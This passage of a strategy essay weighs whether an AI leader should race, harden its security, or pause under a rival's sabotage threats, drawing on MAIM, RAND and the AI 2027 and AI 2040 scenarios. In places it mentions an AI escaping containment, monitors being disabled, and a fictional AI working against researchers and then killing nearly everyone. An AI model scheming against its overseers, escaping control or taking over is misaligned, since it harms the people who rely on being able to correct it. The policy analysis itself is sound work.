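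The essayist Gwern, in *winning arms races*, asks what a country would do with a one-year lead once it had AGI. It could hack Chinese AI programmes, seek approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license the technology to China, or enjoy a year of very fast growth. If it chooses growth, its rival may have AGI a year later. So reaching AGI first protects the leader for good only if it takes drastic action or reaches a settlement. People who want the leader to race for safety need to explain which of these they propose.

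Suppose there is a safe point, and the leader can reach it in 12 months at full speed or in 18 months if it adds six months of safety work. If an attack has a 3% chance of succeeding in any month, the total risk before the safe point is 31% for the racing leader and 42% for the slower one, so speed helps on these invented figures. But if a visible sprint raises the monthly chance to 5%, the racing leader's risk rises to 46%. Racing is more dangerous than the slower path whenever it pushes the monthly chance above about 4.5%.

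A sprint by the leader could easily provoke the laggard to act, because the laggard would see that its last chance was close. *Please don't win the AI race* makes this case by asking American readers to imagine that China is ahead and about to win. The essay sets aside accidents and misuse, and argues that the push to win would end in catastrophe even if the resulting AI were perfectly obedient. It calls that catastrophe "all but guaranteed", which is too strong given how often nuclear powers have decided against preventive strikes. The change of perspective is still useful, since few Americans would expect their own government to watch calmly as China sprinted for dominance.

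A fast sprint can still protect a leader whose rival is unprepared, because it leaves the rival less time to find targets. A rival that could strike later also has a reason to wait, as the discussion of preventive strikes showed. But speed offers little protection if the rival already has the means to strike and is only waiting to see whether it needs to.

States other than the leader's closest rival might also attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Extending the lead over China would not reduce Russia's incentive to attack.

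### The suicide region

A formal model seems to support the claim that players must race whatever the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two equal players who can each deploy AGI at a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth V. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

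- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how bad the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

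With V = 50, D = 100, I = 6 and a 60% chance of safety, deploying first is worth −16 and coming second is worth −40. Both players therefore rush to deploy, although each would get zero if neither did. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −56 and −80, but going first is still better by 24, so both still rush. A larger D widens the range of cases in which both players rush even though they would be better off if neither deployed.

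Waiting doesn't reduce the danger in Tan's model, because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, its rival will deploy an AGI that is just as likely to fail. In a nuclear standoff, waiting means survival and striking first risks retaliation, so higher stakes make both sides more cautious. Tan sees no equivalent with AGI, because a successful winner would dominate its rival so completely that the rival could not strike back. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive advanced AI, this part of the model fails for the United States and China.

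Tan also contrasts the result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can hold back if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The players in that model are deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan's are already in one and take the rival's acceleration as given.

Unlike Tan's players, a clear leader can wait and use the time to make its own system safer, because its rival can't deploy yet. In the model, the chance of safety after τ months of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If 12 months give a 60% chance, spending a seven-month lead on more research raises it to about 77%. With the other figures unchanged, deploying is then worth about 9 instead of −16, which takes the leader out of the suicide region.

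Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring shows the laggard will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can go back to weighing costs and benefits as if it were alone. But Tan expects this to stop being true near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The example can also include the threat of attack. Suppose, in favour of racing, that deploying at once would end the threat, and that an attack during the seven-month wait would hand the race to a rival whose AGI has a 60% chance of being safe. Waiting is still better unless the chance of such an attack is above 51%. If the disaster counts as a loss of 20 instead of 100, the threshold is about a third. A leader needs to be quite sure that an attack will come and make it lose the race before the threat justifies deploying a system this unsafe.

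Distrust of its rival can instead push the leader to race. Suppose the leader thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, going first is worth 10 more. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the disaster. The people most worried about a catastrophe may therefore race hardest if they also think their rivals are careless.

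### What hardening costs

The most obvious alternative to speed is better protection. In 2024 RAND published a report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and defined five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making low-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Leading criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
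| SL5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

The security levels describe protection from theft. Many of the same measures keep saboteurs out of a network, but even an SL5 laboratory could lose a data centre to a missile.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, puts its leading company at SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of the year, with protection from states "barely on the horizon". The limited public evidence about real laboratories also suggests weak security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, concluded that frontier research was vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that security experts at major laboratories assume China has probably penetrated them already. That is hearsay, but security experts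 have little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

In 2025, every laboratory was still years away from SL5, partly because some of the equipment RAND recommends did not exist. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 would keep out everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Attackers have improved since then, as the performance of OpenAI's models on simulated company networks shows.

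Strict security slows research in many small ways. Researchers wait for approval to run experiments, share results with fewer colleagues and lose some of their usual tools. They may also lose the help of the newest model, a loss that matters more as AI does more of the research.

Figures in *AI 2027* allow a rough estimate of the slowdown from restricting researchers' use of AI. In its scenario, the leading company's AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%, and algorithms account for about half of all AI progress. If security rules banned researchers from using that AI, overall progress would slow by 20%. With a later model that triples the pace of algorithmic work, the same ban would halve overall progress. A real laboratory would probably keep some of the benefit, so these are high estimates for this one source of delay. There seem to be no good measurements of the total slowdown from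 defence.

Suppose hardening its security slows the leader by 20% for a year, which shortens its lead by 2.4 months, and cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 30% to 10%. If sabotage would set the leader back four months, hardening saves 0.8 months on average, too little to justify the slowdown. But suppose it also cuts, from 50% to 20%, the chance that the laggard steals the best model and catches up. For a leader seven months ahead, that saves another 2.1 months on average, bringing the total to 2.9 months, slightly more than the slowdown takes away.

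On these figures, hardening is worthwhile only if the lead is longer than about five months, because a leader with a shorter lead has less to lose to theft. The claim that speed is the best protection is therefore most plausible when the lead is narrow. A leader that is far ahead has time to build proper defences, though the work may use up a good part of the time it wanted for safety.

### When security is also safety work

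Some of the time spent on defence isn't lost, because the leader would want some of the same measures even if it had no rivals. Tight control over who can copy a model, records of what its AI agents do and barriers between training systems and the internet also make it harder for a misbehaving AI to escape. OpenAI took its frontier training off the live internet after a problem with its own research model, but the change also hinders foreign hackers. The leader would want protection from tampering too, since an intruder could otherwise make a safe model dangerous or disable the systems that monitor it.

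Air defences and duplicate data centres fail the test. They may protect the lead, but nobody learns anything about alignment from them.

Of the defensive measures, limits on access to the newest models do the most harm, because they can slow safety research more than other work. Much of that research consists of testing the most capable model available and looking for ways around its safeguards. If only a handful of people may use the model, the laboratory can be well protected and still not know whether its AI is safe. The lost margin is the 2.4 months minus any time spent on containment the leader needed anyway. If that is half the time, the leader loses 1.2 months.

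In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh, who has worked closely with the AI Futures Project, is unsure whether building SL5 data centres would be a good policy. One reason is that a developer that expects rivals to steal its models quickly has less reason to push the frontier, so good security could speed up the race. Another is that security would hide progress from outsiders. The effect on incentives is plausible for companies, but a government that fears a rival's dominance would probably push ahead even if its models were easy to steal.

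### Threatening retaliation

A leader can also try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Its missiles, hackers and power to impose sanctions mostly don't depend on how fast its AI programme moves, so it can threaten retaliation just as well if it slows down as if it races. Between nuclear powers, this threat is probably better protection against open strikes than a few extra months of lead.

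Threatening retaliation works less well against covert attacks. In the earlier illustration of a preventive strike, an intrusion that cost the attacker 5 was worthwhile if it had a 10% chance of success. If the victim has a 30% chance of tracing the intrusion and would then inflict a loss of 50, the expected cost rises to 20 and the attacker needs a 40% chance of success. That would deter some attempts. But the leader has to trace attacks often enough for the threat to deter, and a laggard that already expects subjugation may not care much about punishment.

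AI data centres also make a poor basis for deterrence. A country can hide missile submarines so that they survive a first strike, whereas vulnerable data centres may tempt an enemy to strike first. This is a serious problem for a leader that would need its AI to retaliate, but much less of one while the leader can retaliate with ordinary weapons.

### Attacking the laggard first

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan B in *AI 2040* consists of Plan C, in which the United States uses up its lead on safety, plus a fight to stop China from overtaking it. The United States escalates and may sabotage Chinese AI. In the group's short scenario, the conflict follows negotiations that collapse because the Americans won't let China check that they are keeping their side of a deal.

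In an earlier version of the plan, which Marsh sets out, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AI it can still control, and uses the lead to have that AI do alignment research. It works with developers that cooperate and sabotages those that don't, such as Chinese developers. Since the present lead is shorter than a year, the sabotage would have to help create the safety margin as well as defend it.

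If the United States sabotages China's progress and sets it back four months, the American lead grows by four months, which the United States can spend on safety without being any less capable. But if China then sets the United States back four months in return, the lead returns to its original length, and both countries are repairing damage and preparing for the next attack.

Marsh mostly worries about how Plan B would end. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on everyone else, or hand control to superhuman AI systems before it knew they were safe. It could also reach a deal with China later, but by then years of hostile chip production would have made the deal harder to verify. Or China could foresee such an outcome and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Marsh thinks that an international deal would at least halve Plan B's risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of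 people. Most AI Futures Project staff tentatively agree with the post.

Marsh thinks even preparing for sabotage could make a deal less likely, lead China to harden its data centres, or provoke a preventive Chinese attack. A leader that adopted Plan B to protect its safety margin could therefore bring about the attack it feared. Sabotage would also gain much less time than a deal. Marsh still considers Plan B better than an uncontrolled race, because the government would at least be paying attention to alignment.

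### A committee with months to spare

*AI 2027* puts all these pressures into one story, which makes the leader's choice concrete. It is fiction, and its authors chose how it ends, so it can't show what would really happen.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads, and the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once. They can steal the current model, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. The leader's efforts to defend itself can therefore leave its rival with a last chance to act, much as a sprint does.

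The theft happens in February 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a hardened site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. The retaliation has protected neither country, and DeepCent now has a model that can speed up its research.

Later that year, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against them. An oversight committee has to decide whether to slow down, when the evidence of danger is inconclusive and China is only months behind. In one ending, the committee races on and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect system and humanity survives, but a very small group holds power.

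This choice depends heavily on the size of OpenBrain's lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American competitors only one month behind. The table varies the lead further, assuming that the committee wants a four-month pause, the laggard keeps its speed, and an attack would set OpenBrain back another four months.

| Lead before the pause (months) | Lead after the pause | Lead after the pause and an attack |
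|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −7 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |

The threat of sabotage determines who finishes first only when the lead is between four and eight months. If the lead is shorter, the pause gives up first place even without an attack, and if it is longer, OpenBrain stays ahead even after one. Unfortunately, the working range for the real American lead over China is three to eight months, so an attack would matter across much of it.

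The committee cares about safety as well as staying first, since winning with an AI that kills everyone is worth nothing. Suppose the pause would cut the risk of disaster to 10%, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as OpenBrain's own, and the rival's AI has the same flaws because it descends from the stolen model. With a 12-month lead, the committee should pause if racing carries more than a 10% risk of disaster. With a six-month lead and a 30% chance of attack, it should pause only if the risk is above about 26%. With a three-month lead, a four-month pause would let a rival with equally dangerous AI win, so racing on is better at any level of risk, unless the committee can shorten the pause or get the rival to stop too.

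## Whether threats could force the leader to pause

A threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to pause only if the attack depends on what the leader does. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling used the example of a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step. The target will keep walking if he thinks the threat is a bluff, and he has no more reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. For a threat of sabotage to work, the leader must therefore believe both that racing will bring an attack (credibility) and that pausing will avert it (assurance).

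The table uses invented chances and a four-month setback, the central guess for a single successful act of sabotage.

| Threat | Chance of a successful attack if the leader races | Chance if it pauses | Months saved by pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bluff | 5% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Attack comes either way | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Credible threat with assurance | 60% | 10% | 2 |

In the last case, the leader would accept a pause that shortened its lead by up to two months, but not one that shortened it by six. If the laggard paused too, the leader would keep its whole lead, and even a weak threat could be enough to make it pause.

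### Stopping what is already under way

A threatener trying to deter can state its terms and wait, but one trying to compel has to set a deadline, or start doing damage and continue until the target gives in. Schelling pointed out that a short deadline may make compliance impossible, while a long one makes it seem unnecessary.

Complying is also harder for a state that has already started a project. It must publicly give up something it has and may expect further demands, whereas a state that never started can say it never meant to. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that American critics could portray a settlement with China as giving in to blackmail. IAPS suggests that the United States could avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. That would be believable, since OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 for reasons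 unrelated to China.

A rival can also avoid some of the difficulty by threatening sabotage only if the leader takes a step it hasn't taken yet. For example, a threat to sabotage the leader if it lets AI take over its research entirely is a deterrent as long as nobody has done so, and the leader can comply without shutting anything down.

### Why a visible build-up may not lead to war

The case for preventive war discussed earlier assumes that a rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can decide against. If it can choose not to become strong, it doesn't need to promise restraint afterward. A government can't easily stop economic growth, but Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* notes that growth rarely shifts power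 so fast.

In simplified form, their condition for a credible threat of preventive war is

loss to the rival from the power shift > cost to the rival of a war that prevents it

Suppose two states split stakes worth 100 equally, and one of them could raise its share to 80 by investing 5. A war that prevented this would cost each side 10. The rival would lose 30 by letting the shift happen but only 10 by fighting, so it would fight. The rising state would then end up with 35 if it invested, compared with 50 if it did nothing. If the rival can see everything, the rising state therefore does nothing and there is no war. If the investment would raise its share only to 58, the rival would rather lose 8 than fight, so the rising state invests, again without a war.

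War becomes possible when the rival can't see the investment. Suppose the rival has only a 25% chance of discovering a secret programme in time. If it attacked only with proof, the rising state would gain 15 on average by investing, so the rival must sometimes attack without it. In equilibrium, the rising state invests 40% of the time, and a rival that finds no evidence still attacks 75% of the time. In 45% of all cases, therefore, the rival attacks a state that was building nothing. If the chance of discovery were above 62.5%, the rising state would hold back and the rival would have no reason to attack without proof.

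An AI lead only partly fits this model. Governments and companies can choose whether to start a huge training run. But much of the growth in AI comes from private firms selling useful products, so a government that wanted to hold back might have to restrain a whole industry.

The model also assumes that war prevents the shift, but sabotage may only delay it. The next table uses the same figures and still assumes a fully visible programme, but the attack now has only some chance of working. If it fails, the shift goes ahead.

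| Chance the attack works | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below a third | The leader builds and the laggard does not attack |
| Between a third and a half | The leader builds and the laggard attacks |
| Above a half | The leader holds back and there is no attack |

When sabotage has a middling chance of success, the laggard is tempted to attack, but the threat isn't enough to make the leader pause. Conflict can still occur in this range even with complete information. A threat can make the leader pause only if the attack would probably work.

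### How MAIM would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the best-known attempt to build a policy on threats of sabotage. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answered its critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Under MAIM, states watch each other for signs of a bid for dominance. The main sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out all AI research and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It could also leave nobody in control of the result, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to object.

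A state that sees such a project responds in stages, perhaps beginning with covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder steps gives the leader a chance to back down, and each further step shows that the threat is serious. A leader that expects its project to fail before completion has little reason to start it. Strategists call the threat to make a project fail "deterrence by denial". Deterrence by punishment threatens losses elsewhere, so that the target ends up worse off even if the project succeeds.

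Hendrycks and Khoja want states to do more than make threats. They recommend that governments discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, explain the security interests involved and agree on the stages of escalation. They also recommend that states avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a sprint, and gradually open them to inspection. MAIM would give states some years to put a more reliable system of verification in its place.

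This advice conflicts with the case for hardening data centres. Making them very hard to attack protects the leader's safety margin, but it also weakens the threat that is supposed to make everyone slow down.

### Deciding which projects to attack

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the rival making the threat must be able to communicate that line and monitor whether it is crossed. The rival must also be both able and willing to attack. The threatened damage must outweigh what the target would gain by going ahead, and the target must base its decisions on what it stands to gain or lose.

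Abecassis considers the lack of a clear red line MAIM's main weakness. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work grows gradually, so the leader can move towards full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. The rival is also supposed to win access for inspectors by threatening sabotage, but until it has inspectors in place, it may not know when to carry out the threat.

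Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation is a clear enough line, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. That threshold is vague, yet no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. If talks fail to settle where the line is for AI, mild sabotage can show the leader that it has crossed the line.

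The reply works better for extreme acts than for ordinary research. A government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, but a company training its next model to write better code may not. Ambiguity also weakens assurance, because a leader can't be confident of avoiding an attack without knowing what would provoke one. Threats could probably discourage an open, fully automated research programme, but they are much less likely to produce a pause well before that point, when more of the lead would be available for safety work.

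MIRI would draw the line earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. A rival could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would also block many harmless uses of AI, so states would accept it only if they were more worried than they are now.

### How long a pause a threat can buy

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers as arguing that stopping AI development would be about as bad for a state as being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. If so, even with clearer lines, the state might as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

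This objection overstates the harm of a pause, because a pause leaves the programme intact. But complying can delay the leader even longer than the objection implies. If a successful attack would set the leader back four months, the leader would rather suffer the attack than stop for a year while its rival catches up.

Repeated attacks would put more pressure on the leader. Suppose the laggard attacks every six months, half the attacks succeed and each success sets the leader back four months. The leader then loses an average of two months in every six, so it works at two-thirds of its normal speed. To avoid the attacks, it would accept a slowdown of up to a third, but not a complete stop. Stopping would be no worse than the attacks only if they wiped out all the progress it made.

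MIRI doubts that sabotage can do so much damage. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and attackers would struggle to reach enough of the hardware. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but AI development slowed and never stopped. The results of such exercises depend on the organisers' assumptions, though these are consistent with the setbacks estimated earlier. To force the leader to stop completely, the laggard would probably have to threaten other assets as well, which is deterrence by punishment and carries a greater risk of war.

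Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a leader that refuses to stop. Protecting the project would take resources away from research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal the leader's hostile intentions. But if the leader is far enough ahead to have time for safety work, diverting resources could also do harm, since they could come from safety research.

### Whether MAIM adds to the danger of war

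The RAND researchers also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early and start a larger conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that rivals would have reasons to attack each other even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They think agreed stages and better inspection would make those attacks less likely and easier to contain.

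States don't need a doctrine to consider preventive attacks, but a doctrine can still change how likely an attack is. If governments come to see a large training run as a hostile act, they may attack over projects they would otherwise have tolerated. Whether MAIM makes war less likely depends on how much of its advice states follow. Talks and inspection would probably help, but preparing for sabotage without them could easily make war more likely.

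Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear deterrence gives false confidence. They name seven features that made mutual assured destruction work:

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | Missing |
| The target can see the attack coming | Missing |
| The target knows who attacked | Missing |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing |
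| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain |
| States keep control of their weapons | Uncertain |

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is a system of preventive attacks, so it doesn't need retaliation or attribution. A leader may hold back because it fears that its project will fail, whoever causes the failure. But if the leader doesn't know who is attacking, it doesn't know whose demands to meet, and an anonymous saboteur can't assure it that meeting them would end the attacks.

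Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to prevent Iran from building a bomb. States do sometimes carry out preventive attacks, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed its program range from a few months to several years.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient. This would reduce the vulnerability of AI projects that MAIM relies on. Resilience would protect a leader that paused for its own reasons, but it would remove much of the outside pressure to pause.

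### Who would back down

A threat of sabotage also invites a counter-threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse to give in by committing itself to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then decide that living with American dominance was less dangerous than risking nuclear war.

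China would also need to be very confident that dominance was coming. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it would have that confidence, because American and Chinese models have been only months apart and China could probably steal an advanced model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to see the danger as clearly as American ones do. They argue that intelligence services spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so a government wouldn't need much persuading to take the first steps. That is plausible for covert interference, but it is little evidence that a government would bomb a data centre.

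The laggard might have the stronger motive, because it would be fighting for its survival while the leader would be fighting for an advantage it could live without. IAPS notes that the American public doesn't see dominance over every rival as a priority and would badly want to avoid a third world war. But if the leader thinks that pausing would hand dominance to its rival, both sides would be fighting for survival, and the laggard could weaken the leader's resolve only by offering to stop as well.

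### If only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence a possible alternative to a race, but they describe how it could become much more dangerous. Developers may use large numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks, and better surveillance may make covert physical sabotage harder. If both succeed, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and a mistake about what a rival was doing in one data centre could lead to nuclear war.

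Attackers currently seem to have the advantage, judging by how easily OpenAI's latest models broke into an undefended simulated network. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that large data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that fixing all the weaknesses would take a developer significant time and effort. These points suggest that milder sabotage will remain possible for now. They don't show what will happen when AI does most of the defending, which will probably happen around the same time as the automated research MAIM is meant to prevent.

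Deterrence may also weaken as algorithms and chips improve, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect to continue even if states stop the largest projects. Developers may eventually be able to surpass today's best AI systems without big data centres, which would leave rivals with no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that threats could slow progress for a while but probably couldn't halt it permanently.

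### An estimate of one in four

Oscar Delaney, the co-author of the critique with Wildeford, has put a number on how likely MAIM is to describe what will happen. Writing for IAPS, he divides the argument into three steps and gives his own probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects a lone American superintelligence to oust the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power | 70% |
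| China attacks and delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a third world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. This estimate is one researcher's judgement. Lowering each probability by 10 percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising each by 10 points would increase it to 39%.

The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and causes a serious delay but the United States keeps racing. There are two such cases for every three in which the threat succeeds. A six-month delay is longer than the central estimate for a single act of sabotage, so the second step probably requires several attacks or a strike on an irreplaceable site.

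Delaney defines that step by the damage attacks cause, so it leaves out the possibility that the leader pauses before anyone attacks. Elsewhere he recognises that if the US government expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best choice might be not to race visibly. The chance that the threat of sabotage slows the leader could therefore be somewhat higher than 25%. But nobody has observed a government pausing AI development for this reason, so there is no good way to estimate how much higher.

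### What a forced pause is worth

A leader that pauses under threat gains time for safety, but how much depends mostly on whether the laggard pauses too. IAPS expects that a China frightened enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects. That seems reasonable if China fears that superintelligence will escape control. If it fears only American dominance, it would do better to catch up while the United States is paused and then negotiate from a stronger position. The leader would need to know which fear was behind the threat.

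Mutual sabotage could allow more time for safety work without an agreement. If attacks slow both countries by a third, progress that would have taken 12 months takes 18, and a rival that needed seven months to reach the leader's present capability needs ten and a half. The leader stays ahead, and outside researchers have six more months to work on safety. An agreed six-month pause would help safety much more, because the developers' own staff would not have to spend part of that time on repairs.

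Threats could also change what developers build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state under a deterrence regime would want AI that could hold off a powerful enemy, which might encourage systems that seek power. States would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the additional danger is unclear. They leave open whether the extra time for alignment work would outweigh that danger.

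Whether a forced pause is worth the risk of war also depends on how much the extra time would improve the chance of solving alignment. Delaney compares a war, a joint slowdown and a race that the United States wins alone. To illustrate his comparison with invented numbers, suppose an American values a safe future led by the United States at 100, a safe future shared with China at 80, a nuclear war at 10 and a failure of alignment at zero. If racing gives a 40% chance of solving alignment, its expected value is 40. If a joint slowdown raises the chance to 70%, its expected value is 56, and forcing one is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below about 35%. If the slowdown raises the chance only to 55%, the acceptable risk of war falls to about 12%.

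### Threats without a deal, and a deal with threats

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which states keep AI at a low level by threatening to sabotage each other. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI. They compare this scenario, which they call Threat of Sabotage, with three others and rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent order |
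|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, but they show the trade-off well. Compared with today's light regulation, threats lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of war. Some risk of losing control remains because states that no longer feared domination could still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

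Barnett and Scher think the scenario is stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project before a rival completes it. They call the time the rival needs to complete the project its "breakout time". If a state needs three months to notice a secret project and one month to act, it can't stop a rival with a breakout time of three months. States could improve their chances by allowing more monitoring, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, much as naval powers agreed to scrap ships in 1922. Security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but let rival governments see each other's projects and damage them if necessary. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side learned to block the methods its rival had used.

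Barnett and Scher leave open whether there is an acceptable version of putting bombs under each other's data centres. Plan A, the deal that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, contains something close to one. The United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country can disable the computing power that the other builds after the deal takes effect. As 80,000 Hours explains, this could involve off switches that the rival controls, or data centres in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Destroying an empty building abroad would be much less likely to start a world war than bombing one on the rival's own soil.

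The arrangement addresses a danger of a long pause. Chips would keep accumulating during the deal, so if it collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that how serious this problem is depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If an AI takeover was almost certain anyway, a faster race adds little risk. But if the original risk was 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could make the world much less safe. Destroying the new chips would return both countries roughly to where they started.

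Plan A is also more credible than ordinary sabotage, because the agreement guarantees that the damage is possible. It offers more assurance too, because a country that kept to the deal could show it had, whereas a leader that paused under MAIM might have to rely on its rival's spies to notice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint control over the supply of new chips and data centres that both sides audit, so that neither has to trust the other.

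Even if governments agreed on the weapons, they could still disagree about when to use them. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic objected that Plan A has no procedure for resolving disputes about dangerous research except bargaining and threats between leaders. Experts may disagree about whether an AI experiment is dangerous, whereas radar can show that a nuclear attack has begun. A government could also use the off switch for reasons other than danger. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, destroying both countries' new chips could give China an advantage.

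The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure and that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation. That is probably true if the two governments can avoid using the switches in a political crisis. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%, and sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if such a plan is carried out.

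The project acknowledges that the leader has less reason than the laggard to sign such a deal. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could give the leader a reason to sign, since a leader that expects repeated attacks gives up less by agreeing to limits. The threat would have to be strong enough to make the leader negotiate, but restrained enough that the leader still believed its rival would keep a bargain.

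## What rivals can see, and whether a leader can reassure them

Whether a rival attacks depends on what it believes about the leader's programme, and most of its evidence comes from outside that programme. The argument that a visible lead invites attack conflates three kinds of evidence.

A rival may see how large the lead is. It still has hope of catching up if the lead is short, but may have none if the lead is very long.

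A rival may also see how fast the leader is working. A government that watched OpenAI's frontier training stop for 11 days in September 2026 would have known that no sprint was under way. If it had seen only new chips arriving, it might have concluded the opposite. Pace may matter more than the existence of a programme. In a 2016 model of arms programmes by Bas and Coe, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether a state is arming.

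Finally, a rival may learn what the leader wants to do with the AI it builds. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. If Russia had been leading, other states could have taken this as a statement of its aims and a reason to attack. Good evidence that a leader wanted only economic growth would have given them less reason to attack.

Ideally, a leader might therefore hide the size of its lead while showing rivals that it is working slowly and means no harm. This is difficult in practice, because the secrecy that hides the lead also keeps rivals from seeing how slowly the leader is working.

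### Hiding the lead

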